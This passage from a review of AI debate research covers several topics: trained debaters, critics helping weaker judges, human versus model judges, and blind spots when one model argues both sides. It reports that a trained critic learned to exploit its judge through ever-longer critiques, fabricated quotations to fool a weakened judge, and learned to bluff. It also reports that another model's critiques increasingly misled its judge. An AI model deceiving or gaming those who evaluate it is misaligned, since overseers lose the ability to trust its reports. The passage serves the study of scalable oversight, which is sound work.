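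Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs his critiques kept getting longer, and he soon won almost every debate. The researchers had to limit him to 50, 100 or 150 words, which stabilised the game but prevented him from fully explaining subtle errors. They think players trained with debate will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues with a Qwen3-30B model, whose solutions improved while its critiques increasingly misled the judge.

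In another test, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then started inventing quotations from Alice's solutions, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply to the critique had made no difference with the ordinary judge, but with the weakened judge it raised her accuracy almost to the level reached with the ordinary one.

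### When a critic helps the judge

Developers can also use debate without training the debaters, to decide whether a finished answer deserves a reward. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using five pairs of models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A proposer answered the question and defended its answer. A critic, running on the same model, said whether it agreed and argued its case, so the two sides were not always opposed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In a separate setup called consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer.

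The table shows how much debate changed the judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy. A judge can't do well on this score by approving everything. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what it had been told.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
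|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |

The two small changes could be due to chance. With a simpler judge prompt, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers, which matters for training because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces the mistake.

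Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checks the critic's claims. The three pairs that gained met both conditions, and the other two met neither. Five pairs are too few to separate the effects of the two conditions or to establish a general rule, but a developer could measure both before relying on debate. One critique was enough, since further rounds of replies did not change the judge's accuracy.

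### People and models as judges

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, put people and models in the judge's seat. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no special training, defended opposite statements about little-known developments in science and technology. Each judge chose the statement that seemed true, read the debate and chose again. The table gives the share of judges' choices that were correct:

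| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. One model judge did improve, so the paper's title is too sweeping. The best model judges also had little room to improve, probably because many of the facts were in their training data.

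The human result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. People started below 50 per cent accuracy, partly because the researchers recruited many who held a false belief about the topic. A debate that only made everyone unsure would therefore have raised accuracy to 50 per cent through guessing. People in the consultancy condition went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, ending about 9 points behind those who had read a debate. With 507 people across five conditions, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

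Several human judges may do better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers after the debate, weighting each vote by the person's confidence, 65.3 per cent of the group decisions were correct. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further. Requiring a panel of Claude Sonnet 4 copies to reach consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Judges in the minority tended to adopt the majority's answer, whether or not it was right.

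### Why the results differ

The judge matters in all of these experiments. Elasky and colleagues found either a large gain or no gain on the same programming problems, depending on the judge, although nothing was hidden from any judge. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, the same kind of debate helped GPT-5.2 as judge but misled Gemma. Neither the task nor hidden source material can explain these contrasts.

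The gap between critic and judge on the task at hand, the measure Elasky and colleagues use, seems a better guide to whether debate helps than the judge's general ability. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate failed with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge because it was too close in ability to the debaters. But Claude Opus 4.5 gained a great deal from judging debates between copies of its immediate successor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 alone solved 60.5 per cent of the puzzles they debated, while Opus 4.5 alone solved 28.8 per cent, so the debaters could still help the judge considerably.

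Access to information probably explains part of the difference between studies. Quotations from a hidden story give a judge evidence it can't get otherwise. People reading about an unfamiliar technology also lacked the relevant facts, though nobody had hidden them. Most of the model judges could recall those facts, so a debate gave them less new information while still presenting a persuasive case for the wrong side.

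The studies conflict most clearly on replies, which Elasky and colleagues found useless but Kenton and colleagues found helpful to a weakened judge. Training may explain the difference. The untrained critics erred mainly by approving wrong answers, so there were few false accusations to answer. The trained critic had learned to bluff, which gave Alice something to correct. Tests with untrained debaters may therefore miss both the benefits of training and the tricks debaters learn from it.

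### One model on both sides

The reward keeps the debaters opposed, whereas designers of cooperative debate can only hope that members who read one another's answers will remain different. Kenton and colleagues' usual prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded, so his disagreement is weak evidence of an error. Some of his critiques identified steps that Alice had skipped, while others quibbled over the wording of the problem. Opposition is also narrower than the range of views that some multi-perspective systems are meant to provide.

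Opposed rewards also can't give Bob knowledge that he lacks. If Alice and Bob share weights, they may share blind spots, and even separate models often do. For example, Bob has an incentive to object when Alice says that long-term paracetamol use is safe with warfarin, but he can't identify the error if the model doesn't know how paracetamol affects warfarin.

The overlap is only partial, because a model can often recognise mistakes that it would make itself. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, debaters that solved 60 to 74 per cent of the problems judged 76 to 91 per cent of proposed answers correctly. Kenton and colleagues found that the debater Bob could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones fairly well when trained with an answer key, but learned much more slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth.

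Using a different model as Bob might reduce the shared blind spots, but it would use more memory. The second model would probably have to train alongside Alice, because in preliminary trials by Kenton and colleagues, critics with fixed weights did no better than having no critic.
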